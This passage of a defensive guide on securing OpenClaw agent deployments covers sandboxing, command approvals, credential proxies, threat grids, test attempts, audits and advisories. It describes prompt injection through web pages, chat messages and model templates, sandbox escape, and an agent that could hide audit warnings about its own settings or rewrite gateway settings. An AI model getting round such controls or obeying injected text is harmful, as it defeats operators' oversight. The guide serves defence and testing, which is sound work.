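Restricting tools by sender takes even less effort, but a guest's text can still influence a developer's request. OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* therefore treats these limits as an extra layer of defence rather than a way to separate hostile users.

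The main drawback of a second gateway is that the team would have to keep both installations up to date with OpenClaw's frequent releases.

### Fewer tools and a sandbox

OpenClaw's documentation suggests three patterns: a personal agent with full access and no sandbox, a family or work agent with read-only tools in a sandbox, and a public agent in a sandbox with no file or shell tools. The second would work for the question about last night's tests if another program copied the log into the agent's workspace. However, the agent couldn't rerun a test to check its explanation.

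In the sandbox, the agent's workspace can be absent (the default), read-only or writable. OpenClaw does not allow certain folders to be mounted in the sandbox, including those that usually hold SSH keys and cloud credentials. It also blocks the Docker socket, because access to it effectively gives the sandbox control of the host.

A sandbox protects only what is outside it. If the team puts the repository token inside so that the agent can commit code, an attacker can also use the token through injected content.

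Sandboxes can also have flaws. IMDA warns that containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, and that programs sometimes escape from them. Its warning also names virtual machines, but these have their own kernels, so the concern about a shared kernel applies only to containers. The NCSC adds that an agent may find weaknesses in its own sandbox.

### Approval before commands

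OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes five modes for commands on the host:

- `deny` blocks them all.
- `allowlist` runs listed commands and blocks the rest.
- `ask` runs listed commands and asks a person about the rest.
- `auto` has a second model review unlisted commands, and asks a person if that doesn't settle the matter.
- `full` runs everything without asking.

The gateway's settings and a file on the host each contain a policy, and the stricter one applies. If a command needs approval and nobody can be reached, OpenClaw blocks it by default, so an overnight job may fail.

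If the agent handles 100 requests a day with four commands each, `ask` with an empty allowlist produces 400 approval prompts. At ten seconds each, they take more than an hour a day, and the reviewer will probably stop reading them carefully. An allowlist that covers 95% of the commands leaves 20 prompts, which take about three minutes.

An allowlist entry for a language interpreter lets the agent run any program in that language unless the operator also restricts the arguments. A separate strict setting makes OpenClaw request approval whenever the agent passes code directly on the command line.

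If a script changes after a person approves it, OpenClaw tries to block the command. But approvals are a guard against accidents, not a security boundary. They cover only commands on the host, so the agent can still send a message or open a web page without approval.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, advises that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It suggests requiring approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. `auto` only partly follows this advice, because a model decides whether a person sees an unlisted command. But the guidance also recommends a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, so the agencies don't object to automatic review in itself.

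### Credentials and outgoing traffic

Narrowing a credential is often the cheapest control. A read-only repository token, for example, takes a few minutes to create.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. On average, a token stolen at a random moment stays valid for another half of its lifetime, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Short lifetimes help little if the thief can still direct the agent, because the agent will keep receiving new tokens.

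IMDA recommends keeping even these tokens away from the agent. The agent sends each request with a placeholder, and a separate program (a proxy) replaces the placeholder with the real credential from a secure store. The agent then can't reveal the credential in Slack, but can still use it. Unless the proxy also checks what each request does, it will add the credential to harmful requests too. The team also has to build and maintain the proxy, and the agent stops working whenever the proxy fails.

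The same proxy can limit where the agent connects. The NCSC advises blocking connections by default where possible and allowing only the necessary ones. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's more restricted version of OpenClaw, works roughly this way. NVIDIA says NemoClaw holds any connection to an unlisted address until the operator reviews it. Its default list includes GitHub, where an attacker can also have an account, so a proxy that checks the particular repository protects better than one that checks only the website's name.

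Message destinations need their own limits because Slack has to be on the allowlist. Two OpenClaw settings can confine the agent's message tool to its current conversation, but then a developer can't ask the agent in a private conversation to post a summary to the team's channel. The settings don't restrict the shell, and separate permissions control reading messages.

### A reader for untrusted text

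OpenClaw's maintainers suggest using a reader agent with no tools, or only read-only tools, to summarise untrusted text for the main agent. Even if a web page misleads the reader agent, that agent cannot run shell commands.

The summary is still text that a stranger influenced, so an instruction can survive in it. The team can reduce this risk by limiting the form of the answer. If the main agent needs the number of the library version that fixed a fault, the reader can return just that number, and ordinary code can reject anything else. This doesn't work for an open question, such as why the fault occurs, because the useful details are hard to check.

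The default settings can also make this arrangement ineffective. If both agents share a gateway, the main agent may be able to open the reader's transcript and see the original page. The main agent must also have no web tools of its own, or it may fetch pages directly instead of using the reader.

### OpenClaw's hardened baseline

OpenClaw publishes a set of strict settings for operators to copy and then loosen for each trusted agent. This is the September 2026 version:

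| Setting | Effect | What it switches off |
|---|---|---|
| Local connections only, with a token | Other machines can't connect to the gateway | Direct control from a laptop or phone |
| A session for each sender on each chat service | One person's direct messages stay out of another's conversation | Continuity when a person changes service |
| The "messaging" set of tools | The agent keeps tools for messages and past conversations | Web searches and browsing |
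| No automation, command or file tools | The agent can't act on the server | Reading the test log, running tests, editing code and scheduling jobs |
| No starting of sub-agents or messaging of other sessions | Work stays in one conversation | Delegation and parallel work |
| File tools limited to the workspace | None until the operator restores those tools | Later, access to files elsewhere |
| Commands denied, with approval always required | A second barrier if the operator restores the command tool | Later, all commands until the operator changes this too |
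| Elevated mode off | Nobody can use it to run commands outside the sandbox | An emergency shortcut |
| Session tools limited to the same agent, and no messaging between agents | Agents on one gateway stay mostly apart | Cooperation between agents |
| Pairing and required mentions in WhatsApp | Strangers and stray group messages don't start the agent | Immediate access for new people |

The baseline is safe largely because it removes most of what makes an agent useful. With these settings, the example agent could no longer explain why last night's tests failed unless a developer pasted the log into Slack. It could discuss the pasted text and send messages, but it couldn't look up an error online.

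The baseline still lets the session tools reach all of the same agent's conversations, so the team should choose `self` instead. It also doesn't limit message destinations or filter quoted text. Its only chat settings are for WhatsApp, so a Slack team has to write its own.

The sandbox also stays off. This matters little while the agent can't run commands, but if an operator re-enables commands without turning on the sandbox, the commands will run on the host. The same page has a shorter "secure baseline", which covers only connections, pairing and mentions. A team that copies it by mistake will get none of the tool restrictions.

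### Designs that track where data came from

A system can keep a tool but check where the data came from before allowing each use. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, is the starting point for much of this work. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from the untrusted text. The software that runs the program records the source of each value and checks it against a policy before using a tool.

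Suppose a developer asks the agent to post a summary of a web page in the team's channel. The page can influence the summary but not where it is posted, because the developer chose the channel. The method is less suited to a request to follow the build instructions in a README file, because the program must be written before the instructions are read.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, apply mandatory access control, an older method in which central rules govern every access and programs can't override them. They define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that would fulfil a request. For the question about failed tests, that set might contain only reading the log and replying. Software can't determine the set in advance, so their system, SEAgent, approximates it with rules. It labels each agent, tool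 and database, tracks how information moves between them, and blocks particular paths, allows them or asks for confirmation.

No attack in two test collections succeeded against SEAgent. On separate collections of ordinary tasks, it completed about as many as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that isolates tools from each other, lost up to 34% in task success and wrongly flagged up to 20% of tasks that needed several tools. How much usefulness an agent loses to security therefore depends heavily on the design. But Ji and colleagues measured protection and usefulness on different tasks, so the results don't show that one set of rules would achieve both in the same office.

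SEAgent also makes two assumptions that may not hold for OpenClaw. The first is that tools come from a trusted source, which isn't true of many skills. The second is that agents exceed their authority only when outside input prompts them to, but Jha and colleagues saw agents do so after ordinary errors. A shell is also hard to label, because one label has to cover both printing a log and deleting a folder. The example team would first have to adapt the system to OpenClaw and divide the shell into narrower tools.

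### What Microsoft and national agencies advise

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) recommends against running OpenClaw on an ordinary work computer, and suggests that most organisations may be right not to deploy it at all. Those that do should use a dedicated virtual machine or computer, accounts used only by the agent, and non-sensitive data. They should also restrict outgoing connections and plan to rebuild the machine regularly. A backup of OpenClaw's whole folder includes the agent's credentials, so it needs more protection than a backup of the agent's workspace, which leaves them out.

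In their joint guidance, the six agencies go further and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC considers an agent unready for deployment if its users can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. DIGIT reports that the NCSC wants agents to always run in a sandbox, and without a network connection for particularly risky work.

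IMDA is somewhat more permissive. It supports careful experiments but advises against using the open-source version for critical systems or sensitive data. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency refers to the same case study in its advisory, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security considers OpenClaw suitable only for IT experts, according to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines*.

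This advice matches OpenClaw's documentation on separate machines, dedicated accounts and minimal access, but differs most clearly on the defaults. OpenClaw calls them conservative and tells operators, "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape". IMDA calls the configurations "permissive by default", and China's computer emergency response team called them "inherently weak" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

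The current allowlists give more protection than IMDA implies when it warns that the agent may obey anyone in a shared Slack channel. But the critics are right to worry about what happens after the gateway accepts a message. By default, OpenClaw has neither the sandbox the NCSC wants nor the human approval of high-impact actions that the agencies want.

OpenClaw's documentation and the joint guidance also differ on which tasks suit an agent. OpenClaw's maintainers accept a trusted team sharing an agent for company business, even if the agent can change the company's code. That is hardly a low-risk task under the joint guidance, so a company that has to follow official guidance can't use OpenClaw's documentation to show that it complies.

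### Three versions of the example agent

The team compares the agent as installed with two alternatives. The first changes only the list of senders, so that the agent accepts the 12 team members. The second splits the work between two agents, each with its own gateway and machine:

| | Team agent | Lookup agent |
|---|---|---|
| Senders | 12 members, by account ID, in one private channel | All 150 workspace members, in shared channels only |
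| Tools | Reading files | Searching and fetching web pages |
| Data | Read-only copies of the code and test logs | None beyond its conversations |
| Credentials for company systems | None | None |
| Network | Slack and the model provider | Slack, the model provider and the public web |
| Monthly limit on model spending | $200 | $200 |

Each gateway still needs a Slack token and a model key, but neither agent can read them. A separate program copies the code and the logs each night. When developers need information from the web, they ask the lookup agent and pass the relevant part of its answer to the team agent themselves.

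| | As installed | Team-only | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can use an agent | 150 | 12 | 150 |
| Explains last night's failed tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a copy of the log |
| Looks up an error online | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a separate request |
| Runs tests, commits code or schedules jobs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open cells | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Narrowed cells | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Closed cells | 0 | 10 | 6 |

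The team-only version closes all ten cells for other staff and guests but leaves the other ten unchanged. A guest's message that appears in a thread now counts as injected content. This version takes a few minutes to set up and keeps every useful task, so the team should adopt it at once while working on anything more ambitious.

The version with two agents closes fewer cells because it serves the other 138 people again. If the lookup agent also accepted only the team, 12 cells would be closed and 8 narrowed. In full, the grid for two agents is:

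| Source | Disclosing data | Altering or destroying data | Acting in someone's name | Changing later behaviour | Exhausting money or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team member | Narrowed | Closed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Other staff | Closed | Closed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Guest | Closed | Closed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Injected content | Narrowed | Closed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |

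Neither agent can change a file or the repository, which removes the risks in the second column. Other staff and guests can't get private data, because the lookup agent holds only conversations they can already read. A team member can still make the team agent quote the code in the private channel, where anyone added later could see it. A web page could also make the lookup agent send part of a conversation to an outside address.

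The controls narrow the risks in the last three columns for everyone but don't remove them. The agents can still post a misleading reply under their own names, and text in a conversation can influence later answers there. Anyone who can use an agent can use up its monthly budget, though the company can't lose more than $400.

### The remaining risks

The team now has to accept or refuse each remaining risk by name. It makes these decisions with the manager who is responsible for the code:

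- **The model provider sees the code and logs.** The team accepts this only after reading the provider's terms and removing customer data from the logs.
- **A developer may commit a bad fix that the agent suggested.** The grid doesn't count this, because a person makes the change. The team accepts it on condition that a second developer reviews every such fix.
- **The lookup agent may send conversation text to a website.** The team accepts this for general questions and tells staff not to give the agent anything confidential.
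- **The lookup agent may mislead a customer or partner.** The team refuses this risk and keeps the agent out of channels with guests, so the nine guests lose access.
- **An agent may stop working when its budget runs out.** The team accepts this, since nobody depends on either agent in an emergency.
- **A flaw in OpenClaw or the sandbox may remove a limit.** The team accepts this for the copied code. It refuses it for the repository token and the cloud key, and keeps both off the two machines.

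The manager could also reasonably refuse to accept the first risk, since source code may count as sensitive under the joint guidance. The team would then have to run a model on its own hardware or give up the team agent. It could keep the lookup agent either way.

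## Checking that the configuration enforces the threat model

The example team has decided to run two agents, and its grid now marks six cells as closed. Until those cells are tested on the running agents, the grid only records what the team intended. To check a closed cell or an assumption, a person attempts what it rules out and confirms that the attempt fails.

Ordinary software tests can reinforce unsafe behaviour. OpenClaw's Telegram support once had a test that checked whether the agent answered people whose usernames were on the allowlist. The test passed, even though a stranger could take over an abandoned username on the list. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that the maintainers later kept the test but changed its expected result from one accepted message to none.

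### Ten attempts that should fail

The team uses test accounts, a test channel, and marker files and phrases that mean nothing to anyone else, so an attempt that unexpectedly succeeds does no damage.

| Attempt | Expected result | What an unexpected result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A guest's test account messages both agents, directly and in the test channel | No answer and no new transcript entry | An agent still accepts the whole workspace somewhere |
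| A colleague from outside the team joins the private channel briefly and mentions the team agent | No answer | Joining the channel is enough, and the list of 12 account IDs has no effect |
| The team removes a test account from the list while the team agent is working for it | The work stops, and the agent ignores the next message | People keep their access until their last task ends |
| A team member asks the team agent to read a marker file outside its workspace | The software blocks the request | The agent can read other files on the server |
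| A team member asks the team agent to change a marker file among the copied code | The file stays the same | The agent still has a shell or an editing tool |
| A team member asks the team agent to post a marker phrase in the test channel | Nothing appears there | The agent can send messages outside its own conversation |
| A staff member asks the lookup agent for a marker phrase from another channel | The agent can't retrieve it | The agent can read other conversations |
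| A program under the team agent's account tries to reach an outside address that the team controls | The connection fails | Code or logs could leave the server |
| A staff member asks the lookup agent to open a harmless internal page | The connection fails | The agent can reach the company's network |
| The team searches both machines for the repository token and the cloud key | It finds neither | Someone has copied a credential there |

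Operators should confirm that the gateway denies an unauthorised sender, that messages reach only the intended agent, that high-impact tools are blocked or require approval, and that logs and exports hide secrets. Several of these checks resemble those that OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends after each change to who can reach an agent.

A test passes only if the logs show that the tool was missing or that the software blocked the call. If the model declines to read the marker file, the team still doesn't know whether the configuration would have stopped it. For files and network connections, the team can also try the same operation from the agent's operating-system account, without the model.

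An agent that is switched off would pass nearly all ten tests. The team therefore pairs each attempt with a permitted request, such as a member asking about last night's failed tests, and confirms that the request succeeds. The team can also break a control on purpose, for example by adding the guest's account to the allowlist on a spare copy. If the guest still gets no answer, something else is blocking the message, and the original test did not show whether the allowlist works.

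The 14 narrowed cells need a different kind of test because part of each outcome is still possible. For example, the team can test the spending limit by lowering it to $1 and checking that the agent stops.

### What the security audit can and can't find

The command `openclaw security audit` checks an installation for known mistakes. In December 2026, OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* listed more than 120 possible findings, including the setting mismatches described earlier. Others concern short passwords, settings files that other accounts can change, and public rooms whose members can reach an agent that runs commands.

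The ordinary audit reads settings and file permissions without loading the installed plugins. The `--deep` option also contacts the running gateway and scans the code of plugins and skills for suspicious patterns. It scans at most 500 source files per plugin or skill and skips any file larger than 1 MiB. A warning that the scan was cut short means only that some files remain unchecked.

OpenClaw recommends fixing problems in this order:

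1. agents with tools that anyone can reach through open direct messages or groups
2. gateways exposed to the public internet
3. remote control of the agent's browser
4. settings and credentials that other accounts on the machine can read
5. plugins that the operator doesn't explicitly trust
6. models with weak resistance to injected instructions

The `--fix` option handles only a small part of this list. It changes open group policies to allowlists, tightens file permissions and, according to OpenClaw's July documentation, turns secret redaction in logs back on. It doesn't replace keys, disable tools, remove plugins or change how the gateway is exposed. On the example team's first day, it would probably have restricted the Slack channels, but the agent would still have run commands outside a sandbox and without approval.

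An operator can hide findings they have decided to accept. The audit's output then includes a notice that findings are hidden, and the machine-readable version still lists them. OpenClaw requires approval before an agent can change the list of hidden findings from its shell, unless commands already run without approval. They do by default, so the agent as first installed could have hidden warnings about its own settings.

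The audit can only infer from the settings whether several people share a gateway, for example from configured group channels. It can't determine whether those people trust one another, who joined a channel last week, or whether a token can change a repository. It also can't detect a valid setting that the operator didn't intend. If the team's allowlist contains the wrong person's account ID, the audit won't flag it, because the ID is correctly formed. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, consider such errors likely in OpenClaw because its rules apply at several levels and override one another in complicated ways.

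### What the formal models prove

OpenClaw's maintainers have also published results from formal models, which are simplified mathematical descriptions of a system. The models are written in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to another. A program called TLC checks every state a model can reach, within set limits, for any that break a stated rule.

According to OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)*, the models support these claims, among others:

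- A password or token keeps unauthenticated attackers out of a gateway that accepts outside connections.
- A command for a paired device must be on an allowlist and, if the operator requires approval, needs a live approval that nobody can reuse.
- Pairing requests expire, and the number waiting stays within its limit even when several arrive at once.
- In a group that requires mentions, an unauthorised person can't get round the requirement with a control command.
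- Direct messages from different people stay in separate sessions if the operator has chosen a setting that separates them.

The last claim doesn't cover OpenClaw's default of one shared session. In the models, this default behaves as the maintainers intended, but it doesn't provide the separation a team may need.

Many of the models come with a deliberately faulty version. In one, the software checks the number of pairing requests and saves a new request in two separate steps, so overlapping requests can exceed the limit. TLC should find this fault, just as the example team's test should get an answer once the guest is on the allowlist.

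A proof about a model applies to the real program only if the two match. In January, the developer vignesh07 described in *clawdbot-formal-models* how tool names and groups were compared with the actual code, but these are a small part of what the models cover. The maintainers acknowledge that the models and code can diverge, and that some results assume a correct configuration, which is what the example team needs to check. The models don't run automatically when OpenClaw's code changes. The models' repository is no longer public, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

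None of the published claims covers how a language model responds to a misleading web page. The maintainers' models are reasonable evidence that they thought carefully about certain rules, but provide little information about a particular installation.

### How boundaries fail in the software

Correct settings give no protection if the code that enforces them is faulty. In an analysis published in March 2026 and updated in April, Suwansathit and colleagues examined 470 security advisories, or notices of flaws, filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. They grouped the advisories by the part of the system an attacker would use.

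| Part of the system | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming chat messages | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handling of tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text given to the model | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model provider | 2 | 0.4% |
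| Communication between agents | 1 | 0.2% |

The maintainers normally close reports of prompt injection alone, so the small number for text given to the model doesn't mean that injection is rare. The totals also depend on where researchers looked. In February the count was only 190, and rules for commands were the largest group.

The same causes recur across the groups. OpenClaw's developers often made trust decisions separately in each part of the software, so the allowlist fault with changeable names appeared in separate chat integrations and accounted for 13 advisories in the February collection. Developers also assumed that input came from people who meant no harm. For example, the sandbox code passed its settings to Docker without checking them, and the fix added 691 lines and removed six. Another weakness was that the command filter judged a command by its text, which the shell could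 interpret differently.

The flaws in three of the advisories, each rated moderate or high, together let an outsider take control of the host until the maintainers fixed them in February. A team that installed only the fixes rated critical would have left all three unpatched.

An agent can be unsafe even if each of its parts does its own job. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, give the example of a harmless skill whose setup code runs before the permission check. They reduce the faults in such software to five questions that the code should ask at the right moment:

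- Is this text safe to place among trusted instructions?
- Is this input safe to pass to a program that will run it?
- Does this action stay within its sandbox, folder and size limit?
- Is this web request, log entry or error message safe to send out?
- Is this caller allowed to use this function?

Standard code scanners miss most of these faults. Zhang and colleagues tested two scanners on 217 OpenClaw advisories, and the scanners detected 21.7% and 13.8% of them. With rules written for agents, the same scanners detected 66.8% and 75.1%, but they also produced so many doubtful warnings on current code that people would have to sort them by hand. A clean result from a standard scanner is therefore weak evidence that an agent's software is safe.

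A later audit by the security company Trail of Bits found similar faults. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of OpenClaw's own account, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two rated high and none critical. In some cases, permissions failed to carry over when a request passed through several steps, and in others the software checked one thing and then acted on another. The auditors also found that revoking someone's access should affect tasks already under way, which is why the example team's table includes the third attempt. The fixes are in version 2026.8.1 and the long-term support version 2026.7.33.

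### Lessons from commercial agents

Commercial development doesn't prevent these weaknesses. In May 2026, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research described penetration tests of two proprietary agent products, in which specialists attacked the systems with permission from the people responsible for them. One product diagnosed faults in code and proposed fixes, and the other let customers build their own chatbots. In both tests, conducted in 2025, the specialists could run their own code on the machines that hosted the agents.

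Three kinds of safeguard had failed:

- **User approval.** The first product's developers treated a request to start the agent as consent to everything it did. But the person making the request couldn't see all the text that the agent would read.
- **Lists of permitted and forbidden commands.** The software matched the text of commands, but some permitted programs could do more than the developers had realised.
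- **Existing cloud security.** Monitoring looked for intruders from outside, whereas the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend running the agent's code in a sandbox under an account with few permissions, and allowing outgoing connections only to approved addresses. Access to tools should depend on the user, the data and the task. They also recommend filtering the agent's inputs and outputs, and logging its internal steps and its effects on other systems. Stricter development and formal reviews didn't prevent the failures in these products, though two tests are too few to show how common the failures are.

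### A list that fell behind

A configuration can pass every test and still become unsafe after an upgrade. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026; GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr) describes how this happened. The agent had a tool for changing the gateway's settings, and the maintainers kept a handwritten list of settings it must not change. They didn't always update the list when they added new settings.

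A model misled by injected text could therefore change sensitive settings, including some that controlled commands, network connections and credential forwarding, and the changes could survive a restart. Only the owner's sessions had access to the tool, but the advisory still rates the severity as high because the list was meant to protect the settings from the model itself.

Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list with an allowlist. The agent can change a few settings for prompts, models and mentions, and the software rejects everything else. Forgetting an entry now causes a refusal that somebody will probably notice, whereas an omission from the old list caused no error.

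The example team's own lists can become outdated in the same way. If the team agent's settings list forbidden tools, a tool introduced in the next version may be available until somebody adds it. Listing only the one permitted tool keeps new tools off.

### When to review the configuration

Six kinds of change should trigger a review:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new tool | The inventory, and the tests for files, messages and network connections |
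| A new credential | What it permits, which agent can use it and which cells it reopens |
| A new channel or chat service | The tests with unauthorised senders, and who can read the answers |
| A new group of members | Whether they may see and do everything the agent can |
| A new model | The provider's terms, and the narrowed cells that depend partly on the model |
| A new version of the software | Changed defaults, the security audit and all ten tests |

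The last row is demanding because OpenClaw averaged about one release every two days before version 2.0. The team can script most of the tests, or use the long-term support version, which should change less often.

Channel membership can change unnoticed, so it needs a regular check, perhaps once a month. OpenClaw advises operators to make planned changes one at a time and understand the effect of each before making the next. A team that adds a channel and a tool on the same afternoon may not know which one caused an unexpected answer.

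### After a suspected compromise

An unfamiliar paired device, an unexplained bill or a message nobody requested may mean someone has misused the agent. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells operators to contain the problem, replace credentials, examine the logs and collect evidence for a report.

Stopping the gateway is the surest way to contain the problem. OpenClaw also publishes emergency settings that turn off direct messages on four chat services and block commands, but these settings don't turn off group channels. Both of the example team's agents work in channels, so they could keep answering.

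The team should copy the evidence before repairing anything. solomonneas.dev's *Agent Incident Runbook* warns that people restore data before preserving the damaged state, or delete the only transcript that shows what happened. OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder by default, and many computers empty that folder when they restart. The copy should also include the transcripts, settings, memory and skills.

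Next, the team replaces every credential the agent could have read. For the original agent, that means the repository token, the cloud key, the Slack token, the model key and the gateway's own token. The team would also have to examine every recent change to the code. An old token may remain in a background service's settings after someone has replaced it elsewhere.

OpenClaw's incident instructions leave out memory, instruction files, skills and scheduled jobs. If the team overlooks these items, a false note or a planted job could cause the same damage again, even after every password has changed. The safest course is to rebuild the machine and restore them from a backup made before the first suspicious event. Someone should read anything newer line by line before restoring it. The team should also remove any approved senders and paired devices it doesn't recognise.

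Instructions can also persist outside the agent's own files. Waqas (2026) reports in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* that malicious websites could reach a local server running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. The websites could then alter its model templates to plant instructions in the agents that used it. Rebuilding only the agent would have left those instructions in place.

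Before reopening the agent, the team repeats all ten tests. It then restores one channel at a time.

### How someone else can judge the work

A security officer or a customer who had no part in setting up the agents can ask for:

- the written assumptions, with the date of the last test for each
- the inventory of tools, credentials and network routes, with the settings in force and the software version
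- the grid, with the name of the person who accepted each remaining risk
- the machine-readable output of the security audit, including hidden findings
- the results of the ten attempts and the matching permitted requests, with log entries that show what blocked each attempt
- the current members of every channel where an agent answers
- the record of a practice shutdown and restoration

The reviewer can check these documents against one another. If the inventory lists only a file-reading tool for the team agent but the audit contains a warning about commands, one of them is wrong or out of date. The channel lists should contain no guests, because the team decided not to accept that risk.

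The reviewer should also choose two or three of the attempts and watch somebody repeat them, preferably with an account that the team didn't prepare. If the record shows that all ten passed the first time, the reviewer should ask more questions, because most teams will make at least one mistake while setting up two agents. A record of the mistake, its correction and the repeated test is good evidence that somebody ran the tests.
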